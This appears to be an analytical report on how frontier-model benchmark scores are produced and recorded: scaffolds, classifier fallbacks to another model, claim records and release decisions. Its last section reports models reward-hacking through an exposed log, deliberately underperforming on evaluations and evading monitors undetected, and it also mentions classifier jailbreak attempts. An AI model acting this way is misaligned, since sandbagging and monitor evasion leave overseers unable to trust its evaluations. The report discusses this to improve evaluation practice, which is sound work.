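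The objection to tailored scaffolds is that their scores reflect the designer's work as well as the model's. In an ARC Prize example from the spring, a scaffold known as the Duke harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. ARC Prize concluded that scores from such scaffolds don't measure general ability and decided to keep them off its official leaderboard.

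That example is a good argument against scaffolds built around particular games, but it doesn't apply to the Provider Adapter, which contains no strategy for playing them and worked across the 55 private games. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, makes the same distinction. He rules out software custom-made for the benchmark, but accepts general features that are open to all customers if testers report the settings and the cost. He acknowledges that using different settings for different providers creates "a potential parity issue".

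A developer looking for dangerous abilities should give more weight to the tailored result. Sol's score on the public games almost tripled with two ordinary settings. A similar underestimate in a hacking test could lead a developer to release a model with too few safeguards.

A buyer needs the result that matches its own software. A company that uses OpenAI's interface with both settings on can expect behaviour closer to the Provider Adapter result. The Standard result is more relevant to a company that sends requests to several providers through one generic interface that drops the private reasoning.

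ARC Prize now plans to report both results, clearly labelled, which serves both kinds of reader. This is expensive for a small non-profit. Testing Astra with both harnesses at a single reasoning setting cost about $43,000 to $73,000, and all 12 runs exceeded the $10,000 limit per run in ARC Prize's testing policy.

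## Testing Claude Fable 5 when another model gave some of the answers

GPT-6 Astra chose the moves behind both of its ARC-AGI-3 scores itself, but testers could not assume that Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, had given all of its own answers. Classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests for signs of misuse, stopped Fable from answering some prompts, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, often answered instead. On one set of science questions, Fable ranked either second or 94th, depending on how the testers counted the blocked prompts.

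### What happened to a flagged prompt

Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to approved partners. According to Anthropic's launch post, Fable's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model). The biology and chemistry classifier was deliberately broad and diverted most requests in those fields.

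What happened next depended on how the tester reached the model:

- Through the API, the interface that developers use, the tester got a refusal and no answer.
- If the tester had turned on a fallback setting, which Anthropic describes in its developer guide, the API retried the prompt on Opus 4.8 and marked the response to show this.
- In Anthropic's own apps, including the coding agent Claude Code, the switch to Opus 4.8 was automatic.

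*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, reports that Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event, not in the answer. A tester who saved only the answers could not tell which model wrote them.

The name "Claude Fable 5" covered three systems: Fable alone, which left some questions blank; Fable with Opus 4.8 answering those questions; and Claude Code, where Opus 4.8 could take over from Fable partway through a task.

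In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) logged 1,945 refusals through the API, which named Fable as the model every time. They present this as a departure from Anthropic's description of the fallback to another model, but more likely they had not turned the fallback on. On one benchmark, 39 of the 305 refused responses contained substantial clinical reasoning, so a classifier could also stop Fable partway through an answer.

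At launch, Fable also had a limit that testers could not see. thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Anthropic as saying that it would make Fable less effective at developing frontier language models, and that it expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. A benchmark of AI research could have recorded a lower score with nothing in the log to explain it. Within days, Anthropic announced that it would handle these requests like the others, by visibly switching models or giving a reason for the refusal.

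### Three scores from one set of answers

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks. The classifiers let 80 through to Fable, which solves 72 of them. They flag the other 20, and Opus 4.8 solves 14 of those.

| Score | Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | (72 + 14)/100 | 86% | How well does the service do with the fallback on? |
| Refusals as failures | 72/100 | 72% | How well does it do with the fallback off? |
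| Answered tasks only | 72/80 | 90% | How good is Fable at the tasks it is allowed to do? |

In general, let r be the share of tasks flagged, f Fable's success rate on the rest, and o Opus 4.8's success rate on the flagged tasks. Then

blended score = (1 − r)f + r·o.

The first term alone is the score when refusals count as failures. The second term, r·o, is the part of the blended score that comes from Opus 4.8.

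Suppose that Opus 4.8, tested alone, solves 64 of the 80 unflagged tasks and the same 14 flagged ones, for a score of 78%. Fable leads it by 8 points on the blended score but trails by 6 if refusals count as failures. Fable's answered-only score of 90% is 12 points higher than Opus 4.8's 78%, but Opus 4.8's score includes the 20 tasks that Fable didn't answer. On the 80 tasks that both models answered, Fable leads by 10 points.

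### What the evaluators did

Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable for Anthropic before the launch and published a score of 64.9, the highest on its Intelligence Index. That score includes answers from Opus 4.8, which took over on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions.

One benchmark in the index, Humanity's Last Exam, shows roughly how much the fallback mattered. Fable scored 53%, more than 7 points ahead of Opus 4.8, but 9% of the questions fell back to Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.8 got all of those right, Fable's own correct answers make up 44% of the test. About 49% is more plausible, because Opus 4.8 got fewer than half the questions right overall. Fable would then still be ahead, but by about 3 points instead of 7.

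Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) also used the fallback, because the API refused so many biology and cybersecurity questions. With the fallback, Fable scored 93.18% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Vals AI also published a score of 55.56%, which counted refusals as failures. Counting refusals this way lowered Vals AI's overall index only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%.

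If both GPQA Diamond scores come from the same answers, they also limit the third score, Fable's accuracy on the questions it answered itself. Correct answers from Opus 4.8 account for the 37.6-point difference between the two scores, so the classifiers flagged at least 37.6% of the questions. They flagged at most 44.4%, because Fable itself got 55.56% right. The third score was therefore between about 89% and 100%. A reader who saw only the 93.18% score couldn't tell that Opus 4.8 had answered about two in five questions.

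*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of long professional tasks, ran Fable in Claude Code, where Opus 4.8 could take over from it mid-task. The paper reports a pass rate of 22.0% for Fable, compared with 24.0% for GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex and 15.8% for Opus 4.8 in Claude Code. Its results table marks models that use a second model to read the screen, but doesn't mark Fable for the help it got from Opus 4.8.

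*Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives the evaluators' separate results for the two kinds of task, 22.8% where Fable worked alone and 17.6% where Opus 4.8 took part. These average 22.0% only if the mixed tasks were about 15% of the total, or roughly 23 of the 152 public tasks. The article also says that Fable refused about 35% of tasks. If those were the mixed tasks, the average would be 21.0%, so the 35% probably counts something else. On 23 tasks, the difference between 17.6% and 22.8% is about one pass, which is hardly evidence that the switch hurt the score. Fable stays between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 either way.

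ARC Prize did not publish a score for Claude Fable 5 at launch because of Anthropic's data retention terms. Anthropic keeps all prompts and answers from Mythos-class models for 30 days, including those sent through other companies' cloud services. ARC Prize sends its semi-private tasks only to providers that agree to keep no data. It said it would test Fable if it could do so without handing over the questions. It later tested Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic does not list among the models covered by the 30-day rule. This suggests that the retention terms, rather than a general problem with Anthropic's API, prevented the Fable test.

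### Why the answered tasks are not a random sample

The classifiers flag tasks by subject, and subjects differ in difficulty, so Fable's score on only the tasks it answered can be a biased estimate of its overall ability.

Okonkwo and colleagues tested Fable 5 on MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Fable refused 222 of them. It scored 79.7% with refusals counted as failures and 96.6% on the questions it answered, while Opus 4.8 scored 95.0% and GPT-5 96.0% on the full set. Step 1, the basic-science part of the exam, accounted for 92.3% of the refused questions and 45.1% of the answered ones.

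The paper concludes that Fable equals or beats every other model once refusals are left out. For MedQA, that conclusion compares Fable's result on 1,051 questions with the other models' results on 1,273. The published counts allow a rough correction for GPT-5:

1. GPT-5 got about 1,222 of the 1,273 questions right.
2. Fable missed 258 questions, 222 by refusing and 36 by answering wrongly. The other three models all got 215 of the 258 right.
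3. At most 36 of those 215 were wrong answers, so GPT-5 was right on at least 179 of the refused questions, and at most on all 222.
4. That leaves GPT-5 with between 1,000 and 1,043 correct answers on the 1,051 questions that Fable answered, or 95.1% to 99.2%.

Fable's 96.6% could be better or worse than that. The answered-only score is useless when refusals are very common. On RareBench, a test of rare-disease diagnosis, Fable refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases, which left six answers to score.

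Tessl, which sells software for coding agents, avoided the mismatch by comparing Fable and Opus 4.8 only on the 917 tasks that both completed. Fable scored 92.9 and Opus 4.8 scored 92.0. Fable also refused 26 tasks that Opus 4.8 finished, a refusal rate under 3%. If those refusals count as zeros, Opus 4.8 ranks first provided it averaged more than about 32 points on those tasks.

### Anthropic's reasons for the safeguards

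Anthropic mainly argues that the same question can help a biologist or an attacker. It had previously blocked only a narrow group of questions about biological weapons, but was no longer certain that this was enough. In one test, Mythos-class models, which Anthropic had not trained for the task, were better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's shell. This ability is useful for gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

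Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and said it preferred an early release with broad classifiers to a later one with precise ones. It had kept the previous Mythos model from the general public, so the realistic alternative was probably to delay Fable. Most users are also better off with an Opus 4.8 answer than with a refusal.

The retention rule has a reasonable purpose too. Some attacks are spread over many harmless-looking requests, and nobody can detect them without keeping the requests. Anthropic promised not to train on the data, to log every time a person looks at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. These promises don't help an evaluator whose own rules forbid storage.

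The breadth of the biology classifier is harder to defend. Many of the refused questions that Okonkwo and colleagues read were about ordinary topics such as antibody structure or the electrical activity of the heart. The hidden limit on AI development was the hardest to defend, because it could change test results without anyone knowing.

### Which score to use

A buyer whose software will use the fallback should rely on the blended score, and other buyers need the score that counts refusals as failures. Either score applies only if the share of flagged tasks in the benchmark is similar to the share in the buyer's own work. That share varies widely. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded fallbacks on only 2% of the office tasks in its GDPval-AA benchmark. Anthropic's figure of under 5% covers sessions by all users, so a laboratory that asks mostly about proteins can't rely on it.

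The formula above can adjust for this. With the success rates from the invented benchmark, a buyer with 2% of requests flagged can expect a blended score of 89.6%. A biology laboratory with 90% flagged can expect 72%, because Opus 4.8 would answer nearly all of the laboratory's requests.

A comparison of models needs to report every model's score on the same unflagged tasks and the number of tasks excluded. It can also report the blended score, under a name that mentions both models. Artificial Analysis (2026) used such a name a week after the launch, when it listed the system as Claude Fable 5 "with Opus 4.8 fallback".

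A safety evaluator can't rely on any of the three scores. Anthropic explains in its system card that Fable performs much like Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks because the classifiers divert the work, while Mythos 5 scores far higher on tests such as exploit development. Anyone who gets past the classifiers reaches the stronger model. The evaluator therefore needs the Mythos 5 result to judge the danger, and a separate attack on the classifiers to find out how well they protect against it.

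Anthropic's launch post reports that Fable made no progress on its cyber tests, but nobody was trying to evade the classifiers in those tests. It also reports that outside testers spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that works for many kinds of harmful request. But the UK's AISI had made progress towards one in a brief test. Because Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 to partners, most outside evaluators could not measure the underlying ability.

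### When the safeguards and data terms changed

The service behind the June scores soon became unavailable. InfoQ (2026) reports that on June 12, Amazon Web Services said Anthropic had asked it to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users because of a US export-control directive. Public API access returned on July 1.

Claude Fable 5 returned under the same name with additional safeguards, and Mercor, which publishes the APEX benchmarks, tested it again. On APEX-SWE, a software engineering test, its score fell by about 10 points to 54.8%, though it still came first. Almost all the loss was in debugging with monitoring data from running systems, where its score fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. Its score on APEX-Agents, which tests other professional work, hardly changed (43.6% and 43.3%). Mercor attributes the drop to the new safeguards, which is plausible because a weaker model would probably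 have lost points on both tests. By July, the June result would have badly misled a buyer who relied on it for debugging, which is one reason to tie a published score to a dated version of the service.

Fable 5.1 followed on September 1. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) again reports results with the fallback turned on, this time with both Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallback models. Fable 5.1 scored 85.02% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, or 79.03% if every task that used the fallback counts as a failure. The difference is 16 passes, so 16 of the 23 tasks that used the fallback had succeeded.

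The stronger substitute, Opus 5, also makes it harder to compare Fable 5.1 with Fable 5. If Opus 5 scores 7 points higher than Opus 4.8 on the flagged tasks, and the classifiers flag 8% of tasks, the blended score rises by about 0.6 points even if Fable itself does not improve. It is also unclear whether fallbacks became rarer, because Artificial Analysis (2026) reported them as about 4% of output tokens for Fable 5.1 but as 8% of tasks for Fable 5.

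The data terms have loosened a little. As of November 2026, Anthropic's *Covered Models* keeps the 30-day rule as the default for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Eligible customers can now ask for zero retention for a limited time, and Anthropic is introducing an option to keep the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud storage. But Anthropic can withdraw the zero-retention offer, which is for a customer's "own internal business applications" and doesn't clearly include an outside evaluator with a private test.

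## How to record a supplier's benchmark claim

A claim record is a short note of what a supplier claimed, how the supplier got the figure, and what the reader may conclude from it. Recording only a name and a score is not enough. The name "Claude Fable 5", for example, covered three systems at launch, and Anthropic added safeguards within weeks, so a buyer who had written down only the name and a score could soon no longer tell what the score described.

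Such a note is useful even when every supplier is honest. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, OpenAI reports 88.0% for its GPT-5.5 and 84.3% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, while Anthropic reports 88.0% for Mythos 5 and about 81% for GPT-5.5. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) gives both sets of figures and notes that Anthropic used the mini-SWE-agent scaffold. If a buyer recorded only "88% on Terminal-Bench 2.1", the entry could refer to either model.

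### The entries and the reasons for them

The record starts with the claim in the supplier's own words, along with the page and the date, because paraphrases tend to leave out conditions. For example, a launch page may say that a model leads "at maximum effort, with fallback", while a slide in a later purchasing meeting says only that the model leads.

The next details to record are who measured the result and who published it. One launch table can combine the supplier's own runs, figures from a competitor's page and scores from an outside evaluator, so each number needs its own entry. Independent confirmation is rare. In *EVALUATION CARDS*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) analysed about 102,000 published results and found that 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark had a score from only one party. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed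 by more than the study's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Some of those differences are probably due to chance, because the threshold doesn't adjust for the number of questions in a benchmark.

The entry for the task set needs its version, the subset used and the grader's version. The claim "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" leaves out the subset. Reuel and colleagues trace it to one evaluator's report of accuracy on the advanced mathematics part of MATH-500, a smaller set drawn from MATH. The grader's version matters because developers can change the grader while the tasks stay the same. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* lists a version 4.1 with the same 66 tasks as 4.0 and updated graders. Scores from the two versions may not be comparable.

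The buyer records every configuration setting that could change the score. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and got 59% with the setup for its general index and 56% in OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI suggests reporting the expected cost per success along with the budget. If an attempt costs $2 and one attempt in four succeeds, a success costs $8 on average, which may matter more to a buyer than the success rate. The record should also include how the tester chose the settings. If a supplier tried twenty prompts on its own model and one on a competitor's, the comparison is unfair even if both final prompts look reasonable.

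The entry for access conditions should include the company that hosted the model. If the service can pass blocked prompts to another model, the entry should also identify which model produced the answer.

The supplier's omissions are the hardest entry to fill in, because nobody outside the company can list its unpublished runs. A buyer can still compare the launch table with the previous model's and write down any benchmark that has disappeared. The supplier may have a good reason for dropping a benchmark, for example if OpenAI or somebody else has shown it to be faulty, and the buyer can ask why. For benchmarks with published results, the entry covers excluded tasks, failed runs and the fraction of runs that reached the grader.

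The next entry is the supplier's interest in the result, including who paid for the test and whether the supplier could edit the report. It also covers contracts, because they affect which results exist. For example, *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that Cohere's terms forbid customers to use its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". The paper counts six of nine model providers as restricting benchmarking. Five of those six only forbid using the service to build or support competing products, a ban they might or might not apply to benchmarking.

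Evidence status has four levels:

- **Asserted:** the supplier has published a number without enough detail for anyone to repeat the test.
- **Documented:** the supplier has published the configuration and preferably the logs, but nobody else has obtained the result.
- **Reproduced:** an independent party has obtained a similar result with the same configuration.
- **Measured:** the reader has run the test in the configuration it intends to use.

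When a claim compares models, each model's score gets its own status. A reproduced score can still come from a bad test, since anyone who runs a broken SWE-bench task will get the same wrong grade.

The last two entries make the record usable to a decision-maker. The permitted inference is a sentence or two on what the evidence supports, and it should name the tempting conclusion that the evidence doesn't support. The review date is when someone has to look at the record again.

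Some entries will be blank, and the record should give the reason. "Not stated" means somebody read the supplier's documents and the fact was not there. "Not checked" means nobody has looked yet, and "withheld" means the supplier has the information but declines to publish it. Writing "not stated" when nobody has looked is unfair to the supplier and hides work that the buyer could still do.

### Linking the tested model to the model on sale

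The model version looks like the easiest entry, but suppliers often don't say exactly which version they tested. Abraham and Bucknall examined this at nine companies that sell access to their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. For each company, they took the latest public safety evaluation and checked three things:

1. Does it name the exact version that the company tested?
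2. Can customers still use that version?
3. Does it describe the method in enough detail for an outsider to repeat the test?

They found no complete link from a published evaluation to the model that customers receive. Seven of the nine companies report safety scores, and six compare each new version with the last, but readers have no way to tie those scores to a particular version.

OpenAI's report on GPT-5 doesn't say which dated version of the model produced its safety scores. It lists scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API offers dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". Anthropic came closest to linking its scores to the model customers can use. Its report on Claude Opus 4.7 states that the tests used the final released version, which customers can request by a fixed name. But some of its dangerous-capability scores are the highest from several internal versions,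 some without safeguards, so they don't all describe the model on sale.

The same model name may refer to a different model from one month to the next. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while the model behind it changed through ten documented releases. A company that tested "deepseek-chat" at the start of that period and bought it at the end would have received a different model from the one it tested. Only two of the nine companies publish a central list showing which dated version each general name currently refers to.

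Even when the API returns a dated model name with each answer, a customer can't check that the weights, system prompt and safety classifiers are the ones in the published test. The hosting company can introduce further differences. Microsoft's Azure filters content by default, but OpenAI's own API does not. Hosts may also store a model's weights at lower precision to save money, which can change its answers. Of seven hosts, only Together AI disclosed the precision for each model.

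The model host Replicate provides a firmer link between a test result and the model tested. It identifies each deployment by a content hash, a code calculated from the files, so the code changes if the files do. A buyer who records the code during a test can check later that the files are the same. This would be harder for a closed service that combines several models and classifiers, but the supplier could publish a new code whenever any of them changed.

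One person scored the companies from public documents and standard API access, and a co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores. Nobody else scored the companies independently, so individual scores could change. The study also can't detect a change that leaves no public trace. It shows that outsiders can't confirm that the model a company sold is the one it tested, but not that any company sold a different model.

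The buyer copies the full version name from an actual API response into the record, with the host and the date, and puts the name from the supplier's report beside it. If the two names don't match exactly, the entry is "link not established". The buyer can also keep a few dozen of its own tasks and rerun them at every review. This has a good chance of catching a change that matters to the buyer, though it won't prove that the model is the same.

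Any statement that a test environment is isolated also needs an entry. In 2026, misconfigured test environments let models undergoing cybersecurity tests reach the systems of real organisations. The contractor Irregular ran some of those tests. Until someone has tried to reach the outside world from inside the environment, "isolated" describes only what the testers intended. The record should include who configured the network, who checked it, and how and when they did so. If the only evidence is the supplier's statement, the status is "asserted". An open connection can also distort the score, because a model may find answers online. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to switch off internet access unless the task needs it.

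### A record for Anthropic's Terminal-Bench 4.0 figures

Suppose a buyer hears in late November 2026 that Anthropic reported 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 57.9% for GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0. The buyer has looked up independent results but has not yet opened Anthropic's own documents. The first version of the record would look like this:

| Entry | What the buyer can write |
|---|---|
| Claim | Opus 5.5 scores 66.4% and Astra 57.9%; exact wording not checked |
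| Measured and published by | Attributed to Anthropic; who ran each model not checked |
| Task set | Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 tasks; any exclusions and the grader version not checked |
| Configuration | Not checked for either model |
| Access conditions | Not checked, including whether another model answered any blocked prompts |
| Left out | Not checked |
| Interest and contracts | Anthropic sells Opus 5.5 and competes with OpenAI; contract terms not checked |
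| Evidence status | Both scores asserted; independent scores for Astra are close to Anthropic's |
| Permitted inference | Both models deserve a trial on command-line work; the size of Opus 5.5's lead is unconfirmed |
| Review | After reading Anthropic's documents, and again when one evaluator publishes both models under the same setup |

The buyer is responsible for filling in most of the blanks, and Anthropic may well have published the missing information. According to the third-party summary *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, it did so for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reporting five attempts at each of 89 tasks, a limit of 1 million tokens per task, the Terminus-2 scaffold, and the time and memory limits.

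Judging by the two percentages, five attempts per task is a good guess. If Anthropic averaged over all 66 tasks and counted each attempt as a pass or a failure, five attempts per task would give 330 results. Then 66.4% is 219 passes and 57.9% is 191. No smaller number of attempts per task produces both percentages. Five also matches what Anthropic did for Mythos Preview. The entry should still say "not checked" until somebody finds the number in Anthropic's documents.

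The independent evidence is best for Astra. Artificial Analysis ran all 66 tasks three times with Astra at its highest reasoning setting and got an average of 59.1%. Its result in Codex was 56%. Anthropic's 57.9% lies between the two, so there is no sign that Anthropic tested Astra badly. That was a reasonable concern, because a supplier has little incentive to find the best settings for a rival's model.

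The score for Opus 5.5 has less support. In late November, Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro (67.2%), Gemini 4 Carbon (65.2%) and GPT-6.2 Astra (64.1%) as the top three models on Terminal-Bench 4.0. The reported 66.4% would have put Opus 5.5 second, so either Artificial Analysis had no score for it or it scored no higher than 64.1% there. In the second case, its lead over the original Astra in that setup would be at most 5 points, compared with the 8.5 Anthropic reported.

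The two models score almost the same on an older version of the benchmark. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists Opus 5.5 at 87.64% and Astra at 87.27%, both with the Terminus 2 scaffold. That version has 89 tasks, so if Vals AI ran each task three times, the gap is one pass in 267 attempts. The published scores fit two explanations. The models may be equally good at this kind of work, with Anthropic's setup favouring its own model on 4.0. Or the harder tasks in 4.0 may reveal a real difference that 2.1 is too easy to show.

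Chance also matters with only 66 tasks, because a lead of 8.5 points is between five and six tasks. If a model always passed some tasks and always failed the rest, a score near 60% would have a standard error of about 6 points, and running the same tasks more often would not reduce it. The comparison is more precise than that figure implies because both models attempted the same tasks. But the buyer needs the results for each task to calculate how much more precise it is, and should look for those next.

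The buyer can therefore conclude that Anthropic's figure for Astra is plausible and that Opus 5.5 belongs on the shortlist. But Opus 5.5 may not complete 8.5 more of every 100 tasks in the buyer's own business, because Terminal-Bench 4.0 includes scientific, hardware and media work that the buyer may never need, and the buyer will use its own scaffold.

The record is already partly out of date because OpenAI has a newer Astra, which scored 5 points higher than the original in Artificial Analysis's tests, and version 4.1 of the benchmark has new graders. A buyer choosing between the current models would need a new comparison, but the old record would still show why Opus 5.5 was on the shortlist.

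### What existing formats capture

Existing formats and guidance cover parts of such a record. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes Every Eval Ever, a file format with a shared database of results. The Evaluation Cards from Reuel and colleagues combine that database with documentation of the benchmarks. NIST and the International Network have written guidance for people who run tests, as has the Canadian government in ISED Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*. OpenAI has proposed six items for outside evaluators to include in their reports.

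| Format or guidance | What it captures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Every Eval Ever | Who produced the result, the model and how the tester reached it, the settings, and how to read the score | Full support for tests with several agents, images or human votes |
| Evaluation Cards | The same data, plus warnings about missing settings, single-party results and disagreements | Hardware and random seeds; any judgement of how rigorous the test was |
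| NIST AI 800-2, draft | Objectives, choice of benchmark, running the test, analysis and reporting | Types of test other than automated benchmarks |
| International Network guide | Model version, host, code version, safeguards, and settings tried and discarded | Interpretation of results; detailed advice on agents |
| ISED Canada guidance | Purpose, method, configuration, uncertainty and conflicts of interest | A fixed set of fields; a review date |
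| OpenAI list | Type of claim, tasks, tested system, budget, elicitation and validity checks | The evaluator's interest; results left unpublished |

Every Eval Ever is the best starting point for a buyer with many results to store. It accepts incomplete records and marks what is missing. Contributors can't delete a record or quietly overwrite it, so when two results conflict, both stay visible. Of the roughly 230,000 results in the database, only 2% identified the platform that served the model, and fewer than a quarter gave the temperature.

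Reuel and colleagues found similar gaps. In their collection, 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature or the maximum length of an answer. Every result for agents lacked a description of the test plan and its limits. For 180 pairings of a model and a benchmark, both the developer and an outside party had reported a score. The outside parties' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' contained none.

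These figures probably understate how much developers publish. Much of the data comes from leaderboards and automatic conversion, which can record a score but miss the settings on page 150 of a system report. Anthropic's published settings for Mythos Preview could be lost this way. Many of the blanks may therefore mean "not checked", although a reader would take them to mean "not stated". In either case the database doesn't give the buyer the settings, but the buyer can look for them in the developer's report.

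NIST AI 800-2 still appears to be a draft. NIST released it on January 30, 2026, and took comments until March 31, and the International Network's July guide still linked to the draft. Researchers at Princeton University argued in a comment that accuracy is necessary but not enough, and that NIST should make reliability a separate objective. Their point matters to buyers of agents because two agents can both average 60% when one always passes the same 60 tasks out of 100 and the other passes every task about six times in ten. The first is useful once the buyer knows which tasks it can do, while the second needs somebody to check everything. The record should therefore include the results of repeated attempts at each task as well as the average.

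The International Network's guide has the most thorough advice on settings. It recommends that evaluators record every setting they tried, including which ones they discarded and why, and label each log as a debugging, development or final run. Those labels would let an outsider see whether somebody had picked the reported score from several complete runs. But the guide leaves most questions about agents to other documents, and most benchmarks that now influence purchases of coding tools, including Terminal-Bench, test agents.

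Canada's guidance is the most useful on uncertainty and on the evaluator's interests. It recommends confidence intervals for almost every evaluation. For a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, it gives a 95% interval of 74% to 89%, so a second model that scores 87 may be no better. It also recommends that evaluators disclose their relationship with the developer, which OpenAI's list omits. That list is better on how a test can mislead, because it covers what evaluators did to look for cheating, contamination and refusals, and how confirmed cases changed the score.

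Developers that have signed the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI are held to more than voluntary guidance. According to the International Network, an appendix to the Code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to show that the test was sound, that its results apply outside the test, and that others can reproduce them. Abraham and Bucknall say the Code also covers model documentation, monitoring and reports of updates. They criticise European and other rules for relying on terms such as "material change" without saying how large a change has to be.

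Their own proposal would make it clear when to review a record. A supplier would retest a model after a significant change in what it can do or what it refuses, update the documentation if the model's answers to a fixed set of prompts drifted beyond a set limit, and log any change to parts such as the system prompt, safety classifiers or tools. Suppliers have no general duty to do this yet, but a buyer can ask in its contract to be notified of these retests, updates and changes, and review the record after each notice.

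### The cost of full records and the risk to secrets

Evaluators object that full records take too much work. Reuel and colleagues take this seriously and note that organisations have not widely adopted earlier forms and checklists that people had to fill in by hand. A record with 28 fields for every number in a launch table would probably not be widely adopted either.

Software can fill in much of the record. Harbor, which runs Terminal-Bench, publishes job logs that list the agent and its version, the model, the number of attempts, the errors, the tokens and the cost. For example, one line covers Claude Opus 4.7 running in Claude Code 2.1.123 on a single task. It lists a score of 0.60 over five attempts, a timeout error and a cost of $4.60. A supplier that used Harbor would already have these facts and need only publish them. Every Eval Ever has tools that convert results from three common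 test programs into its format.

Rerunning tests costs far more than recording them. IBM Research reports an estimate of up to $370,000 to reproduce the results in the Every Eval Ever database, and that leaves out agent tests, reasoning models and repeated runs, which are much more expensive. Good records let others reuse old results. The Terminal-Bench team gives each task a version number so that, when a task changes, it can tell which earlier attempts to keep, regrade or rerun instead of rerunning everything.

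A buyer needs a full record only for the few figures that might change its choice. It can start with the entries most likely to alter those figures: who measured the result, the exact model, the scaffold, the number of attempts and whether another model gave some of the answers. An afternoon of reading is a small effort before signing a year's contract, but it may not be worthwhile for a cheap tool that the buyer can replace next month.

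The objection about secrets is stronger, because publishing test questions lets developers train on them and publishing a successful jailbreak helps attackers. ISED Canada recommends different levels of detail for different readers. The public would get a description that doesn't help attackers, government bodies and other trusted evaluators could see more, and the developer would get enough detail to fix any weakness. If the questions have to stay secret, evaluators can explain how they wrote and checked them, and publish invented examples.

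Most entries in a claim record don't require suppliers to reveal secrets. Knowing that a supplier used five attempts, a certain scaffold and a limit of 1 million tokens doesn't help anyone cheat on the test. Suppliers can also use confidentiality as an excuse. OpenAI's list applies only "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns", which leaves the supplier to decide what those are. When a supplier withholds an entry, the record should say "withheld" and give the supplier's reason and the name of any outside party that has seen the information.

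A supplier may have good reasons not to publish its system prompt or explain how its safety classifiers work, even though both can change a score. It can still announce the date of any change to them, so that buyers know when to rerun their own tasks. An attacker would learn very little from the date.

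## What a doubtful result can support in a release decision

Developers and buyers often have to decide before anyone has reproduced the result they are relying on. Whether they can use a doubtful result depends on which way it could be wrong. The dangerous error is a score that is too high when a buyer is checking that a model performs well enough, and a score that is too low when a developer is checking that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

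### One fault, two decisions

Suppose a harness counts every run that never reaches the grader as a failure, as HAL's did. A buyer who needs a success rate of at least 25% and sees a score of 30% can go ahead, because the missing grades could only raise the score. But suppose the harness is testing hacking ability, and the developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores 40%. A model with a recorded score of 30% could have a true success rate far above 40%.

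Leaked answers have the opposite effect. The buyer pays for an ability the model doesn't have, while the developer adds safeguards the model may not need, which is expensive but not dangerous.

A buyer and a safety team should also score refusals differently. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a test of practical laboratory knowledge in which GPT-5.2-thinking refused or gave a deliberately limited answer to 30% of the questions, which lowered its score. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, it counts such answers as successes. If a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and refuses 30, a buyer should use a score of 50% and a safety team 80%. The model's real ability probably lies between the two, but the more harmful error is to overestimate it when buying and to underestimate it when judging safety.

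A pass obtained by reward hacking can still be evidence of danger. In one of OpenAI's simulated networks, GPT-5.3-Codex was supposed to recover a password by exploiting faulty encryption. Instead, it read the password from a logging service that OpenAI had left exposed by mistake. OpenAI called this "realistic but unintended tradecraft". The pass is not evidence of the model's skill with encryption, but real networks have exposed logs too.

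A model can also lower its own score. Apollo Research found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions in subjects such as biology and chemistry, and in some cases reasoned about avoiding restrictions on its deployment. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade the company's monitors, it could underperform without being detected by them. This weakens low scores as evidence of inability, whereas a model can fake a high score only by cheating or knowing the answers in advance.

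### Bounds when half the grades are missing

Suppose a model makes 100 runs, and the grader scores only 50 of them and passes 30. If all the ungraded runs failed, the true pass rate is 30%, and if they all succeeded, it is 80%. In general, with n runs, s recorded passes and m missing grades, the rate lies between

s/n and (s + m)/n.

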